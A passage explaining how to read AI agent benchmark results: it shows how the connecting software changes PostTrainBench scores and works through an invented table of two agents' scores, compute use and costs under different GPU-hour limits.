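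For agents, the software includes the program that connects the model to its tools. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in PostTrainBench with OpenAI's own program and 7.7% with an open-source alternative, OpenCode. For Opus 4.5, the choice of program made almost no difference (17.1% and 17.3%). Rank and colleagues ran the OpenCode versions only once, but the twelve-point gap for GPT-5.1 Codex Max is larger than the gap between first and fourteenth place. It is therefore safer to attribute a result to the combination of model and program than to the model alone.

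### Reading a small results table

In this invented example, two agents each train a small model on one H100, with five runs at each of three compute limits. The standard deviation between runs is always three points.

| Agent | Limit (GPU-hours) | Used (GPU-hours) | Delivered compute (10¹⁸ FLOPs) | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 34 |
| B | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.7 | 27 |
| A | 10 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 38 |
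| B | 10 | 9.8 | 2.7 | 37 |
| A | 40 | 4.3 | 2.7 | 38 |
| B | 40 | 39 | 11 | 47 |

With five runs each, the difference between two means has a standard error of $\sqrt{(9 + 9)/5}$, or about 1.9 points.

When both agents are allowed 2.5 GPU-hours, agent A is clearly better, with a seven-point lead. At 10 GPU-hours, the one-point difference is not meaningful. At 40, agent B leads by nine points. If the evaluator had tested only the 10 GPU-hour limit, the agents would have looked interchangeable.

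In the ten-hour runs, both agents trained their models with about the same number of FLOPs and got about the same score, so their training methods seem to be about equally good at that scale. Agent A probably led under the shortest limit because it completed more than twice as much training computation in the same time. Its recipe also scored 34 with 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, and interpolating between agent B's two smaller results on a logarithmic compute scale gives about 33 for that amount. The evaluator could confirm this by rerunning both recipes with equal FLOPs.

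Agent B's score rose by ten points, to 47, when the limit increased from 10 to 40 GPU-hours, so that is probably not its maximum. Agent A was also allowed 40 GPU-hours but stopped after 4.3 hours. Its score of 38 reflects what it does when nobody tells it to continue, not what its method could achieve with 40 hours of training. The evaluator could test the method further by running agent A's recipe on more data or by asking the agent to continue.

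The choice also depends on cost. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, agent A reaches 38 points for about $10, while agent B needs about $25 for 37 points and almost $100 for 47. Agent A is the better choice for a score in the high thirties, but anyone who needs 45 should pay for the longer run with agent B.
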